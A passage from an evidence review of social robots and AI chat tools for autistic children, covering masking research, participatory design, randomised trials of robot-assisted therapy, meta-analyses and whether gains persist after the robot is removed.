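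Some psychologists doubted the theory before these results came out. Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, argued that researchers define it too loosely and confuse it with other ideas. One of their objections, as The Conversation's *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us?* explains, is that feeling what another person feels, which is what empathy means, is different from understanding what they mean. Bollen and van Grunsven, in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, replied that autism research urgently needs an alternative to its usual assumptions, which they consider fallacious and unjust. Their point about justice can stand even if the experiments fail, because whether classmates ought to make some of the effort is a moral question.

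### What masking studies can show about cause

People who want therapy to have different aims also worry about masking, or hiding autistic traits. An observer may think therapy has worked for a boy who is forcing himself to make eye contact and keep his hands still. If masking harms mental health, a robot that trains him to do it could improve his scores but leave him unhappy as a teenager.

Masking is associated with poor mental health. *The relationship between autistic camouflaging and mental health* (Hodge and Meltzoff, 2026) reviewed 48 studies. More masking, or more of some component of it, was associated with more depression in 20 of the 24 studies that looked at depression, and with more anxiety in 18 of 21. The link was usually strongest for "assimilation", or forcing oneself to fit in around other people. Non-autistic people showed a similar and often stronger link, so the explanation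 may not be specific to autism.

A correlation is not enough to show that masking causes the harm. In *Camouflaging in autism*, van der Putten, Mol and colleagues (2025) explain that the cause must also come before the effect and that researchers must rule out other explanations. The team tested the order by questioning 332 autistic adults, aged 30 to 84, twice over about two years. The mental health of people who masked more at the start improved slightly, while that of people who masked less declined slightly. Poor mental health at the start also did not predict a later increase in masking.

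This does not show that masking is harmless. Those who masked most also began with the worst mental health, and extreme scores tend to be closer to the average when measured again. Most participants answered the first questionnaire before the COVID-19 pandemic and the second during it. Many had probably masked for decades, so any harm could have occurred long before the study began.

Several other things could explain the link between masking and poor mental health. Bullying, for example, might make a person both mask and become depressed. *Is social camouflaging associated with anxiety and depression in autistic adults?* found that masking was only weakly linked to symptoms after accounting for autistic traits and age. Part of the correlation may also come from asking people the same thing twice, since Hodge and Meltzoff describe an analysis in which some questions about social anxiety grouped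 with questions about assimilation. A twin study provides better evidence that masking strains the body. *Multimodal evidence and technology−enabled accommodations for autistic adults* reports that people who masked more had higher long-term levels of the stress hormone cortisol, even after the researchers allowed for family factors. Comparing twins helps to rule out upbringing and shared genes, but it can't show whether masking raises stress or stress leads people to mask.

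Little of this evidence is about children. Researchers have validated the main masking questionnaire only for people aged 16 and over. In one interview study, autistic teenagers said that anxiety made them mask and that masking made them feel worse. To find out whether training does harm, researchers would need to assign some autistic children to practise non-autistic behaviour and others to practise something else, such as asking for help, and then follow both groups for years. Hodge and Meltzoff advise caution with treatments that encourage masking. That seems right even without proof of harm, because a child can usually learn to make a request or join a game without learning to hide anything.

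### Who designs the robots, and whom they train

Autistic people might choose different goals for these systems if they helped to design them, but mostly they have not had the chance. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) includes a review, which Rizvi and her colleagues presented in 2024, of 142 papers on robots for autistic people published between 2016 and 2022. Nearly 90% of the papers did not include autistic people's input in the design, and 17.7% did not include their perspectives at any stage, relying instead on therapists, carers or special educators. In 85.9%, only the autistic person was expected to adapt. About 86% of the studies that gave participants' ages included no adults.

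UC San Diego's *Computer Science Researchers Are Getting it Wrong* states that nearly 90% of researchers "didn't bother to ask" whether autistic people need the technology. This goes further than the review, which counted papers, not researchers, and recorded whether autistic people had input into design. The article also reports that about 93.5% of the papers treated autism as a disorder to be corrected. That figure depends partly on definitions, because Rizvi's team classified papers mainly by the robot's purpose and counted therapy as correction. The team also sampled selectively, taking at most the 50 most relevant results from each journal or conference it chose. Practice may have improved since 2022. *Involvement of Autistic Adults in the Participatory Design of Technology* (Maye and Hansen, 2025) describes a growing focus on involving autistic adults.

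The review did not test whether robots work better when autistic people help design them, but it gives one reason to think these robots might suit children better. Rizvi cites research in which autistic children preferred robots that did not look human, yet only 13.9% of the studies used one. A four-year-old who barely speaks is harder to consult than an adult, and autistic adults may not want what the child wants, but researchers can at least observe which robot the child approaches.

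A team at Tufts University used AI to train non-autistic people instead. *NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat program in which the user picks a topic and writes a message to a character who speaks directly and takes language literally. A language model rewrites the message in three ways, and the user chooses which to send. If the user picks "Is there a way to speed this up?", the character may ask whether the user wants a yes or a list of methods. The program explains the two readings and suggests a clearer question. Other exercises cover figures of speech, ambiguous emoji and replies that sound blunt. Three autistic students tried the program at three stages of development and suggested changes. The developers kept the word "autism" out of their instructions to the model to avoid bringing in its biases about autistic people.

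Twelve non-autistic people aged 18 to 34 tested NeuroBridge, each in a single session of about 90 minutes. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average of 5.8 to the statement that it helped them recognise differences in communication, and 5.6 to the statement that it would influence how they talked to autistic people. But several users found the emoji random, and some of the supposedly blunt replies did not seem blunt to them. One user concluded that the character's comprehension was "a bit below average", the sort of stereotype the developers had hoped to reduce.

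The evidence for NeuroBridge has the same gap as the evidence for many children's robots. Nobody observed the users with an autistic person afterwards, and there was no comparison group. Non-autistic people, too, can learn a lesson without being able to use it. After an online course described in Rizvi's dissertation, some colleagues of autistic technology workers had learned what makes communication stressful but still could not choose the better response in a new situation. A version of NeuroBridge for ten-year-olds would need its own trial, in which an observer counted how often classmates included an autistic child before and after using it.

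### Autistic people who want practice

The most practical objection to changing the aims of therapy is that some autistic people want help with conversation now, before everyone else has learned to understand them. Rizvi acknowledges that autistic adults have expressed interest in developing social skills, and recommends supporting them while also encouraging acceptance of different styles. Haroon and colleagues cite research in which autistic workers preferred to ask a language model, rather than coworkers, for help with communication because it was available, neutral and private. Hodge and Meltzoff describe studies in which some autistic people said that even masking eased their anxiety about uncertain social situations, or that they felt satisfied when they did it well.

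Waiting is hard on a child. According to *Exploring the role of interpersonal contexts in peer relationships*, autistic pupils in mainstream classes have fewer friendships than their classmates and experience more rejection and bullying. The parents of a nine-year-old who eats lunch alone may agree with everything Milton wrote and still want their son to practise joining a conversation this term. The Yale families used their robot regularly, which suggests some interest in practice at home, although they had volunteered for the study.

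This reply is stronger for a teenager who asks for practice than for a small child whose parents ask on his behalf. A wish to fit in can come from being bullied, and a good programme would also deal with the bullying. Still, practice and changed aims are compatible. The boy could learn how to join a game while his classmates learn to say plainly whether he can play. For children with DLD, the objection to making a child seem less autistic is weak, because a girl who wants to say "He fell off the bike" is not hiding who she is. The argument that people need other people still applies to her as much as to anyone.

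### Where the four views disagree about facts

- Advocates of practice partners expect children to use with people what they learn with a machine, and many clinicians want to see that shown first.
- Autistics for Autistics believes that AI takes the place of human company, whereas advocates believe it mostly adds practice that a child would otherwise go without.
- Turkle expects an endlessly agreeable machine to make children less patient with people, whereas advocates expect it to give them the confidence to approach people.
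- Clinicians believe that a child who practises without professional direction is more likely to miss needed help or pursue the wrong goal, and advocates think this risk is small for modest exercises.
- People who want to change the aims of therapy believe that training autistic children to seem less autistic harms their mental health, which no study has yet established or ruled out.
- They also believe that teaching classmates and teachers would help autistic children make friends, perhaps more than training the children themselves, and NeuroBridge has not tested this.

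## Do children learn as much with a robot as with a person?

In controlled trials, autistic children have usually improved about as much in therapy with a robot as in therapy without one. But a therapist nearly always took part in the robot sessions, and often operated the robot. The trials therefore compare a therapist who uses a robot with a therapist who doesn't, and show little about how well a child would learn from a robot alone. They also leave out children with developmental language disorder (DLD).

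### Two trials with the same result

*Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials of therapy for joint attention, imitation and turn-taking. In the first, 69 autistic children with an average age of 4.4 attended 12 sessions in a clinic, with or without a robot. In the second, 63 children with an average age of 5.9 had five sessions, and the robot group used a simpler set-up designed for schools and homes. The researchers report that outcomes with the robot were equivalent to those of standard treatment in both trials. In the clinic trial, the robot group was also significantly more engaged.

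The extra engagement apparently did not lead to more learning. The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) reports that the researchers measured engagement by smiling and eye contact. The clinic sessions took place twice a week, according to Byford's *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism*, so the course lasted only about six weeks. Over a year, engagement might matter more if it kept children from dropping out, but it might also fade.

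Children also don't always engage more with a robot than with a person. *Meta-Analyzing the Impacts of Social Robots on Children’s Social and Emotional Development* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which preschool children played "Simon Says" and drew on a tablet with either a robot or a human teacher. The children with the human teacher took part more and showed more positive emotion. In another study the paper describes, autistic children enjoyed sessions with a robot at first, but over time they took part less and behaved worse.

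The standard treatment in the clinic trial was highly structured. Veeva's *The efficacy of robot enhanced therapy for children with autism spectrum disorders*, apparently a copy of the trial's registration, describes it as a mixture of ABA and cognitive behaviour therapy in which the therapist reinforces the behaviour the child is learning. A robot can copy this kind of session fairly easily because each exercise has a set instruction, a short list of acceptable responses and a reward. The trial's result is less informative about looser, play-based therapy, where the therapist follows the child's lead.

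The registration lists the trial as single-blind, which usually means the assessors do not know which treatment each child received. *The DREAM Dataset*, which describes recordings from the same project, names the main measure as the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), in which a trained examiner plays and talks with a child and scores the child's behavior. Scores from an examiner who does not know the child's treatment are more convincing than the opinions of parents who know their child had the robot.

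The project's accounts of the clinic trial differ slightly. According to *The DREAM Dataset*, researchers in Romania randomly assigned 70 children aged 3 to 6. Nine left after the first assessment, some because their skills were already high, and the other 61 were due to have eight treatment sessions. The 2025 paper reports 69 children and 12 sessions, which may include assessments. The difference in the number of children matters more, because leaving children out after random assignment can make the two groups less alike.

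### "No difference" and "equivalent"

A trial can find no statistically significant difference between two treatments simply because it is small. With 69 children in two nearly equal groups, the standard error of the effect size d is about

√(1/35 + 1/34) ≈ 0.24,

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times as far, or 0.47, on either side of the result. Even if the two groups had exactly the same average score, the true difference could plausibly be anything from d = −0.47 to d = 0.47. If standard treatment were really better by half a standard deviation, a trial of this size would fail to detect it nearly half the time.

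To show equivalence, researchers have to do something stricter:

1. Before the trial, they choose a margin, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter to a child. Suppose they choose d = 0.3.
2. They test whether they can rule out that the robot is worse by 0.3 or more.
3. They test whether they can rule out that it is better by 0.3 or more.
4. They claim equivalence only if they can rule out both. In practice, this means that the 90% confidence interval has to lie entirely between −0.3 and 0.3.

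With 69 children, that 90% interval would extend about 0.40 on either side, so a simple comparison of final scores could not show equivalence within 0.3 even if the groups did equally well. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence, the researchers would need about 190 children in each group. They would need roughly half as many if they adjusted for each child's starting score and those scores predicted the final ones well.

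Families and health services may not need a full test of equivalence. If a robot were cheaper or easier to get than a therapist's time, they would mainly want to know that children did not learn much less with it, and learning more would not be a problem. Researchers call this non-inferiority. Testing for it still requires somebody to decide how much learning a child may lose in exchange for easier access. This limit is called the margin, and choosing it is partly a value judgement.

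David and colleagues use the word "equivalent" in their abstract without giving a margin or a confidence interval. Trials of this size are good evidence against a very large disadvantage for the robot groups, but on their own only weak evidence against a moderate one.

Neither trial had a group of children who received no therapy, a second problem that a much larger trial would not fix. The researchers mention this limitation, according to The Star. Autistic four-year-olds develop quickly, and children may score better on a test they have taken before. Suppose children in both groups follow an adult's gaze three times in ten before treatment and six times in ten afterwards. If children on a waiting list would have reached five in ten over the same weeks, therapy accounted for only one of the three extra times, with or without the robot.

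The problem is worse in the trial with five sessions, because five sessions of conventional therapy may achieve very little. A robot could then match the therapy without helping the children much. Researchers could solve this by adding a third group of children who wait a few weeks before receiving therapy, so that nobody goes without treatment for long.

### Adding a robot to a treatment therapists already use

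*Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism* (van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues, 2021) compared a treatment with a robot, the same treatment without one, and usual care. The Dutch researchers randomly assigned 81 autistic children aged 3 to 8 to the three groups, and 73 began treatment. All had an IQ of at least 70 and could say at least single words. Usual care was substantial and could include family therapy, social skills groups and medication.

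Pivotal response treatment, in which the therapist uses what the child wants as the reward for communicating, ran for 20 weekly sessions. Parent and child attended 14 of them together, and in the robot group a NAO robot took part in the first 15 minutes of each joint session. A child who attended all 14 spent three and a half hours with the robot over five months. The therapist controlled the robot. If a child was learning to ask for help, for example, the therapist could have the robot start a game the child could not finish alone, prompt the child to ask, and continue the game as soon as the child tried.

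The researchers measured improvement in several ways at the end of treatment (week 20) and again 12 weeks later. The table gives the percentage of children in each group who improved by the researchers' definition.

| Sign of improvement | Who judged | With robot | Without robot | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social difficulties down by more than 25%, week 20 | Parents | 28% | 13% | 18% |
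| The same, week 32 | Parents | 50% | 12% | 20% |
| The same, week 20 | Teachers | 43% | 13% | 18% |
| The same, week 32 | Teachers | 37% | 17% | 22% |
| Much or very much improved overall, week 20 | Psychiatrists unaware of group | 67% | 44% | 36% |
| The same, week 32 | Psychiatrists unaware of group | 71% | 48% | 45% |
| Lower ADOS severity category, week 20 | Clinicians unaware of group | 64% | 14% | 22% |

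The robot group did best in every row of the table, but the differences were statistically significant only for the parents' ratings at week 32 and for the ADOS. On the parents' full scores at week 32, the robot group had improved more than the group without a robot (d = 0.88) and the usual-care group (d = 0.87), which are large effects for three and a half hours with a robot.

Parents' enthusiasm for the robot cannot easily explain the ADOS result, because the clinicians who scored it did not know which children had met the robot. A more serious weakness is that only one of the trial's 13 therapists learned to operate the robot, and she was also a joint first author of the paper. Her skill or enthusiasm might have produced some or all of the difference. To separate the robot's effect from the therapist's, researchers would need several therapists who each treated some children with the robot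 and some without it.

Other results also make the robot's contribution hard to interpret. The treatment without a robot did no better than usual care, so the robot group looks good partly because its closest comparison group did poorly. Nine of the 25 children in that comparison group stopped treatment early, compared with four of 25 in the robot group. At the end of treatment, parents in the robot group used the techniques less accurately than the other parents, scoring 20% against 36% when researchers rated videos of them playing with their children, so better coaching of parents is unlikely to explain the gains. The two groups also did not differ in how often children began communicating without a prompt, although this was one of the main skills the treatment was meant to teach.

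*Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children* (Hedrih, 2025) reports another result in the robot's favour. Chung and colleagues compared a programme in which a NAO robot assisted a therapist, a comparable programme from a therapist alone, and a control group. The robot group improved more than both other groups in communication and reciprocal social interaction. The control group makes this design clearly better than David and colleagues' because it helps to separate the effect of treatment from ordinary development. However, the children in the robot group had a therapist as well as a robot.

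Results from smaller trials are less consistent. *Comparing the effectiveness of robot-based to human-based intervention in improving joint attention* describes a study of 36 school-aged autistic children who received rhythm games with a person, movement games with a NAO robot, or their usual care. Joint attention improved significantly in the rhythm and usual-care groups but not in the robot group. The robot was at somewhat of a disadvantage because it could not make the same whole-body movements as a person. The paper also describes a study of autistic children aged 4 to 7, in which those who had robot training on top of standard therapy improved more in making requests and starting interactions than those who had standard therapy alone, but not in joint attention. They may have improved more because they received more therapy, rather than because the extra therapy used a robot.

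### Learning about other minds

Researchers have also used a robot to teach autistic children theory of mind, the understanding that other people have thoughts and feelings of their own. For example, if a girl puts her chocolate in a drawer and her brother moves it to a cupboard while she is out of the room, a child who understands what she believes will say she'd look for it in the drawer.

The ISRCTN registration *Using robots-assisted training to boost social skills in children with autism* describes a trial comparing training with the humanoid robot iCub to traditional therapy and to training with a person. The comparison with a person is important because if children learn equally well when a person leads the same exercises, the gains come from the exercises rather than the robot. The results summary in *Enhancing theory of mind in autism through humanoid robot interaction* reports that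 the children's social cognition improved.

The trial has a crossover design, in which each child receives a different treatment in each of two periods. Researchers can then compare each child with himself, so they need fewer children. This works well for a drug that leaves the body within days, but it is riskier for teaching. A boy who learns in the first period where the girl will look still knows it in the second, so the second treatment gets some credit for what the first taught him. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only the first periods, but then they can't compare each child with himself and need more children.

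Improving on such tests is also only a first step, because a child who does better on stories about chocolate may still behave the same way with his classmates.

### A robot dog and a real dog

Van Der Steen, Kamphorst and Griffioen (2025), in *A randomized controlled trial of the effects of dog-assisted versus robot dog-assisted*, compared a robot dog with a live dog in a study of 65 children aged 7 to 16, 31 of them autistic and 34 with Down syndrome. Some children had five 45-minute sessions with a therapist and a live dog, some had almost the same sessions with a robot dog, and some were on a waiting list. Activities included recognising emotions and leading the dog through an obstacle course the children had built. Parents rated their children's social and emotional skills before the sessions, after them, and four to six weeks later.

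Over the whole study, children who worked with a live dog gained more in emotional attunement, such as comforting somebody who is sad, than children who waited. By the end of the sessions, the live-dog group had also gained more in controlling their emotions than either the robot-dog group or the waiting group. The groups did not differ significantly in social confidence, conversation, social understanding or social motivation. The robot-dog group did not improve significantly more than the waiting group on any of the six scales.

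This is weaker evidence against robots than the word "randomized" in the title suggests. The researchers randomly assigned children only to the live dog or the waiting list, and recruited the robot group later. Many therapists gave the live-dog sessions near the children's homes, while one of the researchers gave all the robot sessions at a university. The parents, who did the scoring, knew which dog their child had met. The live dog's advantage was also small, and the confidence interval for emotional attunement just included zero.

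The robot dog was a toy about 30 centimetres long, so the result may have little bearing on NAO or iCub. The study still helps test whether novelty explains the improvement. If children improved simply because something new and exciting was in the room, the robot dog should have helped too.

### Who was operating the robot

How much people controlled the robots varied widely between these trials. In the Dutch trial of pivotal response treatment, the therapist decided when the robot gave the child an opportunity, a prompt or a reward. A person also controlled the NAO robot that did not improve joint attention in the trial with 36 children. The robot dog, by contrast, responded to voice and touch through its own sensors and barked or wandered about when nobody gave it a command, although a therapist still led the session.

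The European project aimed for something in between. *Developing and Validating a Supervised Autonomous Robotic System for Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Cao, Esteban and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot with "supervised autonomy", meaning that software chooses the robot's next action based on what its sensors detect, while a therapist watches and can step in. According to Byford, a human therapist supervised the robot-assisted therapy in David and colleagues' published trials.

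A person operating a robot does much of the difficult work of interpreting the child and choosing a response. When a four-year-old mumbles "ca" and looks at a toy car, a therapist who knows him can tell that he is asking for it and make the robot hand it over at once. Software might not detect the word, then wait and repeat the question, which could teach the child that talking doesn't work. Results from a robot operated by a person may therefore not hold for an autonomous one, even if the two look the same and use the same games.

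Who operates the robot may also matter. Van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues point out that earlier studies that found no added benefit from a robot had only three to six children and four or five robot sessions, and that in one of them a technical assistant operated the robot. In their own trial, a trained therapist operated it. But that trial also used more varied games and prompts, and many more sessions, so therapist control is only one possible reason for its better results.

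Success in these trials did not simply depend on whether a person controlled the robot, since people operated it in both the Dutch trial and the disappointing one with 36 children. A direct test would keep the robot, games and therapist the same and randomly assign children to sessions in which either a person or software chose the robot's actions. If children learned equally well either way, trials with human-operated robots would be a much better guide to products that run on their own.

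### Pooling the trials

*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) reviewed 34 randomised trials of robots for patients of all ages. The autistic participants were 3 to 12 years old. Five trials, with 151 autistic children in total, provided results on social and communication skills that the researchers could combine. On average, children who used a robot did better than those in the comparison groups by g = 0.45, which puts the average child in the robot groups ahead of about 67% of children in the comparison groups.

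The 95% confidence interval around that average runs from −0.52 to 1.42. At the lower end, the average child with a robot would do worse than about 70% of the comparison children, and at the upper end better than about 92% of them. The trials are therefore compatible with harm, no effect or a very large benefit. Values near 0.45 fit the data better than those at the ends, but five small trials cannot establish whether robots help on average.

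A prediction interval answers a more practical question: if another clinic ran a similar trial, what might the true effect be there? It has to allow for two kinds of uncertainty, about the average effect and about how much the effect varies from place to place. Kim and Jeon estimated the variance between trials at 0.453, and their confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.35 for the average. With only five trials, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. The prediction interval is therefore

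0.45 ± 2.78 × √(0.453 + 0.35²) ≈ 0.45 ± 2.11,

or −1.66 to 2.56. Nobody seriously expects robot therapy to set children back by 1.66 standard deviations. The interval is so wide because the trials disagreed considerably and there were too few of them to show why. A clinic that bought a robot on the strength of the average alone would be taking a gamble.

The five trials probably disagree partly because each used a different main measure. Two found large effects (g = 1.07 in each) on how often children showed joint attention or used gestures. A third used a broad rating of autism traits and found no significant difference between groups. Robots may be better at teaching specific behaviours that children can practise than at changing how children communicate in general, but five trials are too few to confirm this.

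Another of the five studies compared a robot with a therapist for teaching eye contact and found similar improvement in both groups. It had only 15 children, aged 4 to 7, so the 95% confidence interval around the effect size (d) extends by more than 1 in each direction. The study therefore provides almost no evidence on whether the robot and the therapist are equally effective.

Kim and Jeon rated the certainty of the pooled result as very low, partly because all five trials involved autistic children and humanoid robots. That is a drawback for a review of all patients, but not for a parent of an autistic child. Their other reasons still apply, including the wide interval and that children and therapists always know whether there is a robot in the room. The comparison groups also ranged from active treatment to waiting lists, so the average of 0.45 doesn't measure how robots compare with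 people. The review includes no trials from after 2024, so it leaves out the two by David and colleagues and the one by Chung and colleagues.

### Why a larger analysis looks more certain

Zhang and colleagues reached a more confident conclusion by combining 66 studies of 3,468 children and adolescents up to age 18. The average effect on social and emotional skills was g = 0.322 (95% confidence interval 0.157 to 0.486). For children with special needs, a category that included autism, reading difficulties and diabetes, the average was 0.385 (0.159 to 0.611).

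The two analyses do not contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues' average is smaller than Kim and Jeon's and falls well inside Kim and Jeon's interval. The analyses differ mainly in precision, because Zhang and colleagues combined 166 effect sizes and Kim and Jeon combined five.

Zhang and colleagues got much of that precision by including evidence less directly related to autistic children's communication. Most of their effect sizes came from typically developing children. They counted outcomes such as confidence, mental effort and positive mood, and sometimes trust in the robot. A child can trust a robot more without getting better at talking to people. They also accepted studies with weaker designs, and rated 27 of the 66 at high risk of bias in how researchers assigned children to groups. If keener families chose the robot, for instance, their children might have improved more anyway.

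The 166 effect sizes came from 66 studies, an average of about two and a half per study. Zhang and colleagues took steps to avoid counting the same children repeatedly, but if some children are still counted more than once, their confidence interval is too narrow. They estimated that about 91% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The average effect is therefore a poor guide to what any one robot will do for a particular child, and a prediction interval would be much wider than the confidence interval they report.

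The robot's role was the only feature that made a statistically significant difference. Robots that acted as teachers did no better or worse than the alternatives, with an average effect of 0.001 and an interval from −0.209 to 0.211. Some studies in the analysis compared robots with other technology rather than with human teachers, so this result is not good evidence that robots and human teachers are equivalent, even though the interval fits within a margin of 0.3. Among children with special needs, robots that acted as peers or companions had a clearer benefit (0.454) than those that acted as tutors (0.243, with an interval that included zero).

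Robots that use generative AI had a larger average effect than conventional robots (0.474 against 0.307), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Only two of the 64 effect sizes for children with special needs came from generative AI robots. The other 62 came from robots that followed a program or were controlled by a person.

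## Do the gains carry over to people when the robot is gone?

A child can do well with a robot for reasons that don't apply to people. Suppose a robot turns its head towards a toy car, and a six-year-old looks at the car nine times out of ten. He may have learned that people look at things that interest them, or that when the motor whirs, something on that side is about to light up. He would get the same score with the robot either way, but only the first lesson will help him when his sister glances at the door because their father has come home.

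Equal results in trials that compare robots with therapists, such as the two HealthDay summarised, cannot show whether the gains carry over once the robot is gone, because both treatments could be equally poor at changing what children do with other people.

### What a test of carry-over needs

To test whether gains carry over, researchers need to measure how the child behaves with people before the robot arrives. After the training, someone who took no part in it should spend time with the child, without the robot and in activities unlike its games. An observer who doesn't know which children had the robot should score the child's behavior. The study also needs a comparison group, to allow for ordinary development. Researchers need to measure again weeks later, since a child can use a new skill with people at first and then lose it.

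Taking the robot away also helps test whether it caused the gains. Doctors sometimes stop a drug to see whether the symptoms return, and if they do, the drug was probably working. Similarly, if a child's scores rise while he has a robot and fall back once it is gone, the robot probably caused the rise, but he has not kept what he learned.

### The Qrobot trial

*Beyond Usability* (Meng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese trial of Qrobot, a small talking desktop robot that tells stories, runs quizzes and asks children to name the feelings of people in pictures. The 40 autistic children in the trial were 5 to 9 years old and had been using a Qrobot at home for up to three months. The researchers randomly assigned half the families to keep using the robot as usual and half to store it out of sight for eight weeks.

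The table gives average scores at the start and the end. Lower scores are better on the two anxiety measures, and higher scores are better on the others. A negative d means the children who kept the robot scored lower at the end.

| Measure | Who answered | Kept the robot | Lost the robot | d at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social motivation | Parents | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 | −1.75 |
| Empathy | Parents | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 | −0.90 |
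| Reading emotions from photographs of eyes | Children (test) | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 | −1.08 |
| Anxiety | Parents | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 | −0.92 |
| Anxiety and depression | Children (questionnaire) | 64.0 → 40.2 | 69.2 → 68.8 | −2.30 |

Social motivation here means how much a child seeks, keeps up and enjoys contact with people. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average child who lost the robot ended up more socially motivated than about 96% of those who kept it. Children who kept it became less anxious, which is a benefit because anxiety is common in this group.

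Interviews with parents gave some idea of what the scores might mean at home. A nine-year-old boy who kept his robot could answer its questions about emotions in pictures, but seemed unsure what to do when his sister cried. A six-year-old went off to play with his robot when guests came. Among the children who no longer had a robot, a five-year-old began bringing his mother books to read to him, and a nine-year-old girl fetched a blanket for her mother, who had a headache.

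Measures of satisfaction would not have revealed any of this. The children who kept Qrobot gave it an average of 98 out of 100 for ease of use, but that figure is hard to trust. The questionnaire has ten statements, including one about whether the system's functions were "well integrated". Half of the statements are negative, so a child who agreed with everything would give a score of 50. For the average to reach 98, nearly all of these young children must have alternated between strongly agreeing and strongly disagreeing from start to finish.

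### Reasons to doubt the result

None of the five measures records what a child did with another person. Parents supplied three of them, including social motivation, and they knew whether they had put the robot away. Those who had were probably watching for changes and more likely to remember moments when their child approached them. The emotion test is less open to this bias because the children took it themselves, and those whose robot had been put away also did better on it. That suggests the difference was not only in the parents' perceptions. However, the test used photographs, so it doesn't show whether a child would comfort someone who was upset.

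Removing the robot also changed what parents did. Of the 18 families in that group with usable results, 11 described more shared activities, such as reading and outdoor play, and nine described more television or tablet use. Many of these children therefore spent more time with a parent once the robot was gone. If that extra time was what helped, a family could add it without giving up the robot.

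Nobody logged how much the children used Qrobot. Of the 19 families who kept it and completed the trial, 16 said their child used it daily or almost daily, but they didn't say for how many minutes or whether anyone joined in. With a usage log, the researchers could have checked whether social motivation fell most in the children who spent the most time alone with the robot, as one would expect if it was taking the place of people.

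The groups also differed somewhat at the start. The children who lost the robot had a longer recorded history of autism (20.8 months against 15.2), presumably counted from diagnosis, and may have had more therapy. The results changed little when the researchers allowed for this and for age. The same children began with social motivation scores 2.3 points lower. Chance differences like this tend to shrink when the groups are measured again, but such a small gap can explain little of the 13-point difference in how the two groups changed.

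The size of the effects is a better reason for caution. In the pooled analyses of robot trials, deliberate teaching with a robot improved children's skills by an average of roughly 0.3 to 0.45 standard deviations. In this study, putting a toy in a cupboard apparently had about four times that effect. The changes in scores were also surprisingly uniform. The published confidence interval for the emotion test implies that individual children's changes typically differed from their group's average change by only about 1.3 points, on a 28-item test where children can guess if they don't know the answer. Young children's scores usually vary more than that.

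The team has published two accounts of what appears to be the same trial, with different figures. The figures above come from the fuller account, in which 37 of the 40 children had usable data at the end. In the other, Meng and colleagues report that 40 of 44 children finished, and that those who lost the robot ended with an average social motivation of 37.2 rather than 41.2. That would reduce the effect size from 1.75 to about 1.3, which is still very large. The test statistic they give (t = −3.98) fits a group of 18 children, not the 21 they describe, so at least one of these figures is wrong. They also cite a paper about motivation in sport as the source of their social motivation scale, perhaps because the two scales share an abbreviation. These may be clerical errors, but they make it hard to know which figures are correct.

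Even with perfect data, the trial could only compare keeping a robot with losing one, because every child had one at the start. It had no group of similar children who had never had a Qrobot. If such children's social motivation also rose from 33 to 41 in eight weeks, the robot was probably holding the other children back. If it stayed at 33, having a robot and losing it, or what parents did afterwards, must have helped. Parents deciding whether to buy a robot therefore learn very little from this trial. It is more useful to parents who already own one, since putting it away for a few weeks is free and, by most accounts in the interviews, upset the children only briefly.

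### The Yale children before, during and after

Scassellati and colleagues tested children's joint attention with a person in their month-long home study of 12 autistic children aged 6 to 12. While playing with each child, a researcher slipped in six prompts to see, for example, whether the child followed a glance, answered to a name or returned a greeting. Thirty days before the robot's first day, the nine children in this analysis, aged 7 to 12, scored 16.9 on average. They averaged 15.7 on the first day, 20.9 on the last day and 18.2 thirty days after the robot left.

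The average score fell by 1.2 points in the month before the robot arrived, so measuring the gain from the day it arrived slightly overstates it. Measured from the average of the two scores before the robot, the gain was 4.6 points, and the children kept 1.9 of them, or about 42%. Their last average score was only 1.3 points above their first, which could be ordinary variation, since the change before the robot arrived was almost as large.

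The rise during the robot's month is more convincing. The study had no separate control group, so the month before the robot served as the comparison. If children had improved just by growing older or repeating the test, their scores should also have risen in the other two months, but they fell slightly in both. The study was open-label, so everyone knew when the robot was there, which may have influenced the scoring. Families also kept up their other therapies throughout.

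Scassellati and colleagues treat the decline after the robot's removal as further evidence that the robot had caused the improvement. That is a fair inference, but to a parent the decline also means that a month of almost daily practice did not produce a lasting skill.

Caregivers also noticed changes outside the sessions. On a five-point scale, their average rating for how often the child started communicating with other people rose from 3.0 on the first day to 3.9 on the last. All 12 caregivers answered 3 on the first day, so they probably understood it to mean "the same as usual". If so, their later answers were judgements of how much the child had changed, and after sitting through a month of training, they may have hoped that it had worked.

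Children with lower nonverbal reasoning scores gained most in joint attention, but they also started with lower joint attention scores and had more room to improve. Their larger gains therefore don't show that robots suit them best.

Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati (2025), in *Gaze Behavior During a Long-Term, In-Home, Social Robot Intervention for Children*, later used software to track the gaze of 13 children from the project, aged 6 to 12, through 156 hours of recordings. The children turned to their caregivers more often in the last week than in the first. They also held eye contact with a caregiver for longer after seeing the robot turn towards that person, as its designers intended. Because the robot was present throughout, these findings don't show whether the gains carry over to times when it is gone.

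Other results from the recordings are less encouraging. The children's looks at their caregivers got shorter over the first three weeks and only partly recovered in the fourth. Caregivers looked at their children less and less, even though the robot was directing the children's attention to them. A caregiver's typical look at the screen lasted 166 seconds, compared with six seconds for a look at the child. Ramnauth and colleagues also found that the children's behaviour towards the robot and the screen began to vary much more after two weeks, once the novelty had worn off, and they recommend that similar studies run for longer than two weeks.

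### Why the two studies seem to disagree

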